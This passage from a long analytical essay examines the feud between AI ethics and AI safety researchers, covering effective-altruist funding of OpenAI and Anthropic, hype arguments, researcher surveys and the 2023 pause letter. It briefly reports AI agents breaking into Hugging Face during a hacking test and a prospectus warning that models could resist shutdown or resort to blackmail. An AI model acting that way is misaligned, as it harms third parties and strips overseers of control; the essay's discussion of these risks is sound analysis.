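A better example, which she left out, is the $30 million grant to OpenAI that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2017. The grant covered three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), he and another board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, because it thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important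 if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It also hoped that a close relationship with a leading laboratory would make research on AI risk more respectable.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It was right to publish this. But Open Philanthropy based the grant partly on its judgement that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, and a reader could reasonably wonder how independent that judgement was.

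Some people who cared about AI risk objected at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman reasoned in 2017 that if the money from Open Philanthropy's grant meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else. He thought it was getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

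The connection with Anthropic is much stronger. Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, that May. Jaan Tallinn led it, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, took part. Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, which SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported on 29 April.

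The two rounds add up to the $704 million in Gebru's essay. She made a minor error in dating all of it to 2021, since more than four-fifths came in 2022. She was right that most of the money came from billionaires in the movement. FTX alone invested $500 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. That is 71% of the total.

This money gave FTX only about 7.8% of the company, and the movement's share of Anthropic's funding soon shrank. In autumn 2023 Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate filed to sell most of the stake for $884 million. The largest buyer was an investment company with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Effective altruists' money therefore mattered most at the start, when Anthropic had about 40 employees and before ChatGPT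 made investors eager to fund such companies.

People also moved between these organisations. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left with at least nine colleagues. Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Daniela told Wired that year that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. A critic on the movement's forum quoted this sceptically in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. Shultz also doubted it, pointing out that the couple's wedding website had described both of them as excited about effective altruism.

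Anthropic's wider staff may be less committed to effective altruism. More than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, an organisation close to the movement, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Even if all of them still worked at Anthropic, they would make up about 1% of its roughly 5,300 employees. But many effective altruists never take the pledge, and the founders have had far more influence over the company than the average employee.

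### How much did this speed up AI?

Effective altruists funded an AI laboratory, but AI might have advanced just as quickly without them. People who worry about extinction from AI have argued at length about whether effective altruists sped it up, because if so, some of their own allies made the danger worse.

In one forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had talked to Karnofsky about the $30 million grant saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without it. OpenAI had existed for more than a year when the grant was made. The commenter thought that without the money, OpenAI would probably have looked for investors sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019.

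Another participant wasn't satisfied, because research at the frontier depends partly on luck, and money buys more attempts. They compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of drawing an impressive model. With these invented numbers, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of at least one success. A laboratory that can already afford 1,000 draws is almost certain to succeed, and 30 more draws add about a thousandth of a percentage point. OpenAI's founders had promised up to $1 billion, so if all of that was available, the grant made little difference. But the full amount might not have been available, and nobody knows the real odds.

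The grant may have had more effect through the people who followed it than through the money. In *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, one participant guessed that effective altruists and longtermists who worked at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years, while the money had done very little. The participant did not think the grant was responsible for most of these people being there, and said their guess was higher than those of most people they talked to. Even so, someone on the safety side was accepting much of Gebru's case.

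Others in the discussion thought the influence justified the grant. One argued that if the grant had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, it would be an excellent trade. Someone replied that the real speed-up was probably far larger. Karnofsky has said that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but that this isn't the only consideration. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon reinstated him. This suggests that board seats gave safety advocates less control over the company than they may have hoped.

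Gebru's case is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI equaled 3% of what OpenAI's founders had promised, whereas FTX supplied most of Anthropic's early money. Anthropic might have found other investors, but before ChatGPT it would probably have raised less or waited longer. It later became one of OpenAI's main competitors. People who agree with Anthropic's founders can reply that a careful competitor makes the race safer, but that is true only if its good influence on other companies outweighs the harm from added competition, which can't be determined from who invested in it.

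### Is talk of extinction advertising?

The hype argument doesn't depend on who funded whom. Critics who make the distraction argument already claim that talk of existential risk attracts investment by making AI sound powerful, and gives executives more say over policy. Bristow and colleagues add that it helps companies recruit people who want important work. If governments respond with expensive rules, large companies can afford to comply, but small ones may be unable to. Companies may also escape rules on the products they already sell, because politicians are not discussing copyright, surveillance or badly paid workers. Academics and campaigners can therefore help the companies without meaning to. Some AI ethics researchers want AI safety researchers to acknowledge this, whether or not the danger is real.

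Critics say that companies use warnings about extinction to get burdensome regulation, and also that they use them to avoid regulation. These claims are in tension, though both could be true of a company that wants strict rules for future models and none for the ones it sells now. But if supporting a rule and opposing it both count as evidence of the same strategy, nothing a company does could count against the theory.

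The argument also tends to merge two claims, that AI will be immensely powerful and that it might kill everyone. Investors need to believe only the first. In *AGI Funny Business (Model)* (2024), an episode of their podcast, Bender and Alex Hanna discuss with the journalist Brian Merchant how AGI once seemed to be OpenAI's only business plan. OpenAI appeared to be attracting money by promising that its models would one day work out how to make a profit. This is a good criticism of that promise, but it has little to do with the claim that AI might kill everyone.

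The investor Marc Andreessen objects strongly to the warnings, which is hard to explain if they are simply good for business. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, he regards people who want to slow AI down as no better than murderers. *Effective obfuscation* argues that his "effective accelerationists" and the effective altruists both assume superhuman AI is near, which leaves little room for discussing the hidden labour behind AI, biased algorithms or artists' rights. If so, optimism about AI distracts people just as effectively as warnings of extinction do.

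Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows how a company talks about extinction when it is asking the public for money. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the prospectus said that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compared the filing's 93 pages of risks, out of 335, with SpaceX's 38 out of more than 250. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the risks also include Dario Amodei's reputation.

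A warning in that part of a prospectus is weak evidence of either marketing or sincerity, because companies must disclose their risks and lawyers have good reason to include anything shareholders might later sue over. The founders' accompanying letter is closer to advertising. In it, they write that anything as powerful as AI can be used for ill as well as good, and that they started Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers.

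Investors still valued Anthropic at a record $1.5 trillion, which shows that a company can warn about human extinction and sell its shares, but not that the warning helped. The $16.3 billion it took in during the first half of 2026, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, is a more obvious attraction. The filing also presents danger as a business risk, because a serious accident with any company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to stricter regulation. It also lists disputes over the use of copyrighted work to train models, a problem that years of talk about extinction have not removed.

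### Do the people who warn have something to sell?

Defenders of AI safety often point out that many people who warn about extinction have no stake in an AI company. Hinton had left Google, and Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt, which would be disastrous for the companies that the warnings supposedly promote. These examples refute the idea that the whole concern is a marketing campaign, but not the milder claim that companies make use of it.

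The reply is less comfortable than it was in 2022, because Anthropic's success could soon pay for a great deal of AI safety work. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit. Moskovitz moved his stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which supports AI safety.

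If an organisation expects donations from Anthropic's founders or staff, it has an interest in the company's share price even if nobody there gets rich. It may also hesitate to call for a law that would hurt the company. In 2021, when much less money was involved, Cremer and Kemp described a similar fear of offending donors. The size of the Anthropic donations is uncertain. The founders are free to withdraw their promises, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price also fell below its starting level within a week.

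A financial interest is a reason to check somebody's claims more carefully, but it doesn't make them false. Suppose a chemical company says that one of its products is lethal in the wrong hands and asks the government to license everyone who makes it. The company might be hoping that its competitors can't afford the licences, but the product could still be lethal. The government should get independent tests of the chemical and have somebody other than the company write the rules. Both sides of the dispute over AI could support similar measures for AI, since the conflict of interest gives critics a reason to want independent experts.

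### Are the risks still speculative?

In her essay Gebru called the danger a "hypothetical AGI apocalypse imagined by the privileged few". "Hypothetical" was a fair description of the evidence in 2022. The best-known AI systems produced text and pictures, and Galactica could not produce text reliably. Nobody could point to a serious case in which an AI system had acted against outsiders in a way its developer had not intended. The case for extinction risk depended on an argument about how a far more capable system would behave, together with signs of fast progress such as those Aaronson mentioned. Such an argument can be good before anything has gone wrong, but it was not unreasonable to want to see an example first.

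By 2026 companies had begun to build agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, cites the year's cybersecurity incidents as an example of how autonomous AI can produce unintended results. According to CBS News, Anthropic also warns there that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail" to keep themselves running. These warnings are about what might happen, and they come from the company that makes the models, so they are weaker evidence than the break-in.

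The break-in makes it hard to maintain that loss of control is purely speculative. A developer lost control of its own AI agents and Hugging Face suffered for it, so this is a present harm, with a victim and a company that ought to answer for it. The break-in also weakens one argument against worrying about advanced AI, that systems which only string words together can't do anything dangerous by themselves. The damage to Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents understood what they were doing.

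But extinction would require much more. An AI system would need an aim that conflicted with human survival, and it would have to pursue that aim while people tried to stop it. It would also need a way to kill everyone, including people who live far from any computer. The Hugging Face agents were taking part in a hacking test, so their break-in is less surprising than if they had been doing somebody's accounts, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it understood what had happened. The incident is evidence about the early steps toward extinction, but it is little evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. People who gave extinction a one-in-a-million chance because they thought AI would never escape its developers' control should now raise their estimate, though those who doubted that any machine could kill 8 billion people have less reason to change their minds.

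The new evidence also supports part of Gebru's argument, a part that doesn't depend on believing in an AI apocalypse. Anthropic told investors that new models could develop so quickly that it might not have time to evaluate them and make them safe. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, said the company was asking people to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Gebru made a similar point in 2022, when she said that fear of AGI was helping to fund the race to build it.

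The critics have mostly kept to their earlier position. In 2025, Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con*, subtitled "How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want". The book came out before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it doesn't include their response to it. In her forthcoming book, *The View from Somewhere*, Gebru argues for technology that serves more than industry and government, according to Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru*.

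After the summer's incidents, the newsletter writer Shultz mocked the "unsettling, hyperspecific" predictions that people in AI make about superintelligence. But his main complaint was that Anthropic's listing had made a group of effective altruists extremely rich, and that they think they know better than everyone else where the money should go. He cited a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, deciding where to donate $10,000, reckoned that an adult's death was two or three times worse than an infant's. (Amodei later changed his mind.) A reader could share Shultz's unease about so few people directing so much money and still think those people are right about the danger from AI.

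## How much of the opposition comes from people who work on present harms?

Many people who object to AI safety or longtermism don't study present harms for a living, including Shultz, who writes a newsletter. AI ethics researchers were among the best-known critics in 2022, but nobody appears to have measured what share of the opposition they account for. The best available data show only that very few AI ethics papers attack AI safety.

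### What different critics object to

People who think AI safety gets too much attention, or the wrong kind, often have little else in common. They fall into at least six groups.

| Group | Main objection | Example | Prominent in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics researchers | Fear of AGI helps companies and takes attention from present harms | Gebru's Wired essay, November 2022 | Yes |
| Machine-learning scientists | AI is unlikely to escape human control | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in a podcast interview, March 2024 | Some, but more so from 2023 |
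| Philosophers | Longtermism gets morality wrong | Crary's essay on longtermism, 2023 | Some, such as Setiya |
| Dissenters inside effective altruism and existential-risk research | The field's assumptions are too narrow and its donors too powerful | Cremer and Kemp's "Democratising Risk", December 2021 | Yes |
| People who want faster development | Delaying AI costs lives | Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", October 2023 | Mostly later |
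| AI companies | A proposed law would be too burdensome | OpenAI's opposition to the California bill on catastrophic risks, August 2024 | Mostly later |

Machine-learning scientists dismissed the danger long before 2022. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

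LeCun's reasons are more detailed and have little to do with present harms. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. In that breakdown, LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that work like spam filters and are at least as clever as any system that tries to manipulate them. He also thinks new technology has always led to countermeasures, and that AI breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

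Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, because that would take extremely complex software that never had a bug. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. Both men think extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues found that this was typical of the podcast's guests, who differed over existential risk mainly because they made different forecasts and had different views of cause and effect.

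Crary objects that adding up people's well-being is the wrong way to do ethics. She would still think so if AI systems kept escaping their developers' control, whereas LeCun might change his mind.

The groups overlap, which makes counting harder. Torres used to be a longtermist, attacks the view on moral and historical grounds, and wrote the TESCREAL paper with Gebru, so Torres could go in any of three rows. Cremer and Kemp wanted more research on catastrophes, so they count as critics of longtermism but arguably not as opponents of AI safety. OpenAI is even harder to classify, because it opposed the bill after its chief executive, Altman, had acknowledged the danger by signing the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

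Counting critics also doesn't measure their influence. According to Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, large American companies asked the European Union to exempt their general-purpose AI from its strictest rules. Lobbying like this may obstruct AI safety more than any essay does, but a count would give one lobbying campaign less weight than two magazine articles.

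People other than AI ethics researchers also use the distraction argument. Clegg used it as an executive at Meta. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, as writing that the March 2023 letter "distracts from the real issues". They could go in either of the first two rows, because they also called the risk speculative. The essay on the three factions also warns against letting doomsday scenarios distract people from more immediate concerns. It appeared on Bruce Schneier's site, which is best known for computer security.

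An essay on Schneier on Security describes the people focused on the here and now as the most prominent opponents of the "doomsayers". It credits four of them, Meredith Broussard, Safiya Umoja Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Cathy O'Neil, with years of warnings about inequities in AI. But warning about discrimination is different from attacking AI safety, and the essay gives no example of any of the four attacking it. A count of opponents could easily make the mistake of treating work on present harms as opposition to AI safety, which would wrongly include most of a research field.

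In 2022 the best-known critics were fairly evenly split between people who had worked on present harms (Gebru, Bender and Mitchell) and people who had come from the study of existential risk (Torres, Cremer and Kemp). But the split depends on who is counted. Adding just Setiya and Swaim, who both criticized MacAskill's book, would make people from AI ethics three of the eight.

### How many AI ethics papers attack AI safety?

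For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers available by July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES and covered every year since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they drew the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including papers that had not been peer reviewed.

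A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" meant how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions. "Integration" meant how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated a score of 3 or 4 as high, which gave four possible modes:

- Radical confrontation (high engagement, low integration): the paper discusses the other field's positions mainly to reject them.
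- Critical bridging (high on both): it deals with the disagreements and looks for problems the two fields can work on together.
- Compartmentalised coexistence (low engagement, high integration): it includes both fields' concerns but avoids the disagreements between them.
- Disengagement (low on both): it keeps to its own field.

They had the full text of 3,536 papers, and 95.4% of these were disengaged. The other 163 consisted of 72 that coexisted, 59 that sought bridges and 32 that were confrontational. The two fields differed in how often they did each. (Some of the counts below follow from the published percentages.)

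| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Bridging | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |
| Coexistence | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, a difference too large to put down to chance. But AI ethics can look either hostile or peaceful depending on which percentage is used, because the 26 confrontational ethics papers are 81% of all confrontational papers and 1.5% of ethics papers.

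Only 47 ethics papers engaged closely with AI safety, and 26 of them (55%) were confrontational, compared with 6 (14%) of the 44 safety papers that engaged closely with AI ethics. Researchers at the ethics conferences very rarely write about AI safety's positions, and when they do, they reject them about as often as they try to build on them.

Many of the papers classed as "radical confrontation" are probably milder than the term suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as an effort to discredit the other side, but a paper could get the necessary scores through ordinary criticism. One of their examples argues that fears of losing control assume a competence that AI systems in use often lack. This argument is not abusive, and it is close to LeCun's view that the danger is overstated.

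Most of the confrontation wasn't about extinction either. A second language model sorted the papers by theme, and found that 14 of the 32 confrontational papers had something substantial to say about catastrophes and how people frame them. Twelve of the 32 dealt with methods for teaching AI systems what people want. A typical objection was that people's values conflict, so nobody can combine them into a single target for a system to aim at. Someone could believe this and have no opinion about whether AI might kill everyone. (Nobody checked this second round of sorting independently.)

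The model's scores are only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read all 172 papers that the model had first put in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 random papers that it had classified as disengaged. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons for each score they disagreed with, and changed their own score if they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

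The random sample of 100 papers is also too small to rule out missed confrontation. Even if the model had been right about all 100, it could have been wrong about as many as 3% of the other disengaged papers. That would be about 100 papers, three times as many as the confrontational ones it found. So confrontation is probably rare, but the true figure could easily be quite different from 1.5%.

We also can't infer what the researchers think from their disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, which seems too strong for most of these papers. Someone who tests a loan algorithm for bias has little reason to mention extinction. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Some of the researchers may have no view of the other field, while others may despise it but prefer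 to get on with their work.

The study also counts papers rather than people, so a professor who wrote five of the 26 confrontational papers would be counted five times. AIES had early links with the existential-risk side, so some of the "ethics" papers may be by people sympathetic to AI safety.

The most serious limit is that much of the dispute took place outside academic conferences. The sample excludes Gebru's essay in Wired, Torres's essays in Current Affairs and Aeon, and all Twitter posts. It includes "Stochastic Parrots" as a FAccT paper, but that paper was not about AI safety. A researcher who published ten papers on discrimination and denounced effective altruists online every week would appear in the data only through ten disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their sample may not reflect social media or the forums where safety researchers talk to one another.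 Their figures are good evidence that AI ethics researchers don't devote their academic work to attacking AI safety, but provide very little evidence of what those researchers do elsewhere.

### What do AI researchers in general worry about?

AI ethics is a small part of AI research. If doubts about the risk of extinction from AI are common in the rest of the field, most people who hold them will not be AI ethics researchers.

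In the summer of 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey polled 480 people who work on language processing, and 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey took place some months before ChatGPT's release, so the result is useful mainly as a record of opinion at the time.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a journal article by the research project AI Impacts, reports the largest survey since then. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 people invited. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that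 he had read the questions and declined to take part because many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. If many other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

Field asked more directly about objections to AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 replies. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, if everyone answered both questions.

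Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, while 43% thought the risks were overstated. The first question is the closest these surveys come to measuring outright opposition. Estimates of how many AI researchers oppose AI safety could therefore vary widely depending on which question is used, even with the same respondents.

Field's survey also found a lot of doubt outside AI ethics. Respondents rated their agreement that the risks are overstated on a five-point scale. People in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, compared with 1.57 for safety researchers. He did not report AI ethics researchers separately. The groups were small, with about 18 people in industry, and nine out of ten people he emailed did not reply, so the exact averages matter less than the overall pattern.

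Some doubters may not know the argument they doubt. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. It is the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist shutdown. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. People who already worry have more reason to read about these ideas, so this correlation doesn't show that reading about them would make people worry.

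When surveys offer a wider choice of risks, many researchers express concern about present harms. In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for the report *Visions, values, voices* (2025). According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% were concerned about misinformation, 65% about the use of personal data without consent and 59% about cybercrime. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam took the results to mean that, on the whole, researchers are not concerned about that threat.

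This makes many AI researchers closer to AI ethics than to AI safety in their concerns, but not in their general attitude to AI. 54% said AI has more benefits than risks, and only 9% said the opposite. Gebru's view of the industry is much more negative. These researchers answered two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so later researchers might rank loss of control higher.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a smaller survey from 2025 that covered another present harm, the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Of the 76 AI practitioners surveyed, who came from universities and companies, 64% said companies should not be allowed to train AI on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent. 90% of the 212 members of the public who took part said the same. Loakman and Lin recruited through email lists, social media and personal contacts,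 so neither group is a representative sample. Many of the practitioners who objected presumably did not think they were taking a side in a dispute about extinction.

The experts who took part in a larger study in late 2025 didn't divide their worries the way the dispute does. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 of them over three rounds, and let them see one another's reasons before they revised their answers. When asked for the three kinds of risk that most concerned them over the next five years, they chose these most often:

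| Risk | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

The first and last are central subjects in AI safety, while critics such as Gebru have long written about the concentration of power. No risk was a top concern for even a third of the experts. They also rated each risk's likely severity, and the five highest averages were nearly tied, between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. It would be hard to sort the experts into two camps by their answers.

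Saeri and colleagues also reported that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome from 18 of the 24 risks if governments and organisations took no extra precautions. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so the result doesn't measure belief in extinction.

### Does most of the criticism come from AI ethics?

Effective altruists discussed this in 2023, after some hostile press coverage. One said that most of the criticism came from people in AI ethics, and advised effective altruists who worked on AI to help them achieve their goals. Others doubted that this would win over the harshest critics. One said they had only seen hostility from the ethics side towards the safety side, but admitted that their sample was sure to be biased. Another thought people paid far too much attention to a few angry people on Twitter, and had seen no evidence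 that most FAccT attendees were hostile.

The first person was probably describing their own experience accurately. An effective altruist who followed the news in 2022 and 2023 would have often come across Gebru's criticism, because she was famous, wrote essays in prominent places and attacked the movement by name. Machine-learning scientists who think it's silly to worry about extinction usually don't argue about it in public, and company lobbyists prefer not to be noticed. Someone who judges the opposition by published attacks will therefore count nearly all the critics like Gebru and hardly any of the others.

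The error could be large, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose there are 2,000 AI ethics researchers, of whom 50 criticise AI safety in public. Suppose 43% of 40,000 machine-learning researchers think the risks are overstated, as in Field's survey, but only 40 say so in public. AI ethics researchers would then make up 56% of the public critics, although 97.5% of AI ethics researchers would have said nothing in public against AI safety. Even if all 2,000 privately thought the risks were overstated, about 90% of the people who thought so would work in machine learning.

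Hostility from the safety side may be less visible for a similar reason. In the same discussion, someone argued that AI safety researchers had long had much more influence over how companies developed large models, so AI ethics researchers had to rely on public criticism. A safety researcher who thinks work on bias is trivial can leave it out of a research agenda or grant programme without writing an essay about it, and a count of attacks would miss this. This is a plausible explanation for some of the imbalance, but it can't be tested with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data because they did not study funding or influence.

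At the end of 2022, it was reasonable to say that much of the most prominent criticism of AI safety came from AI ethics researchers. That description fits less well from 2023 onwards, as Andreessen, LeCun and companies fighting legislation became more prominent critics.

No source supports a percentage for AI ethics researchers' share of the opposition, in 2022 or since. The 81% from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data doesn't measure that share, because they compared only two academic fields and their sample didn't include Crary, Andreessen or OpenAI's lobbyists. Any claim that AI ethics researchers make up most of the opposition is therefore a guess, though it is fair to say that the field supplied several of the critics whom people in AI safety heard most often.

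## Did the dispute ease after 2022?

The dispute did not ease among its best-known participants. In autumn 2026 Gebru and Bender were criticising AI safety on much the same grounds as in 2023, although AI agents had by then broken into real companies. But some ethics and safety researchers have worked together, and in 2026 part of the political left, which had long distrusted AI safety, began to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

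### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 could have brought the two groups together, since both wanted outsiders to restrain AI companies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

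By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Musk's got the most attention, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the economist Daron Acemoglu also signed. So did some people who work on ethics, such as Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, signed too, a few months after his company had called restrictions like OpenAI's "paternalistic". (Häggström, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh were also signatories, so none of them is a neutral commentator on the dispute.)

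The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had instead argued that language models do harm even though they understand nothing. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

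On 31 March the paper's authors replied in a joint statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", because people who believe software has a mind may blame it for what it does and forget the company that built it. They pointed out that the letter had listed eugenics among technologies with only "potentially catastrophic" effects, when eugenics had already done great harm.

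The two texts overlap a good deal in what they wanted governments to do:

| | The open letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training of larger models | A pause of at least six months, then official tracking of the most capable systems | Rules that protect people's rights and interests; no position on the pause itself |
| Synthetic text and images | Watermarks and records of origin | People should always know when they encounter them |
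| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits, certification and new regulators | Companies must disclose their training data and model designs |
| Responsibility | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for what their products produce |
| Work | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not academics who depend on Silicon Valley either; the people most affected should have a say |

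A legislator could have put most of both columns into one bill. The reply also unfairly claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter's signatories had asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and had proposed watermarks as a partial remedy. But the letter did not mention the low-paid workers behind AI systems or the use of people's work without permission, which were the first harms on the critics' list.

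The deeper disagreement was about whether anyone had to accept the technology at all. The letter's signatories wanted to give society "a chance to adapt". The reply described the race to build larger models as a series of business decisions, "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". Someone with this view may find a six-month pause too timid, since the same companies would resume the race when it ended.

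### The extinction statement and Bletchley Park

The May 2023 statement on extinction gave the two groups less to agree on, because it was a single sentence that proposed no audits, liability rules or watermarks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), its signatories included hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The March letter had called on those companies to stop what they were doing, but the May statement included no specific demands of them. This made it easier to suspect the companies of advertising, and Nature's editorial against talk of doomsday followed within weeks. But the lack of policies also allowed people who would never have agreed on a law to sign the same statement.

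The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November prompted similar complaints. Shortly before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to say that the summit was marginalising the workers and communities most affected by AI. They objected to both the choice of participants and the topics.

The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London as the summit opened. She asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan. The journalist Shakeel Hashim recalled this use of "existential" in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* and complained that the word's true meaning is "we might all die". Harris's usage was far from Ord's definition, but she was making a claim about priorities: losing your health care is a disaster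 for you whether or not humanity survives. People can agree with her without denying the risk of extinction.

### Who writes papers with whom?

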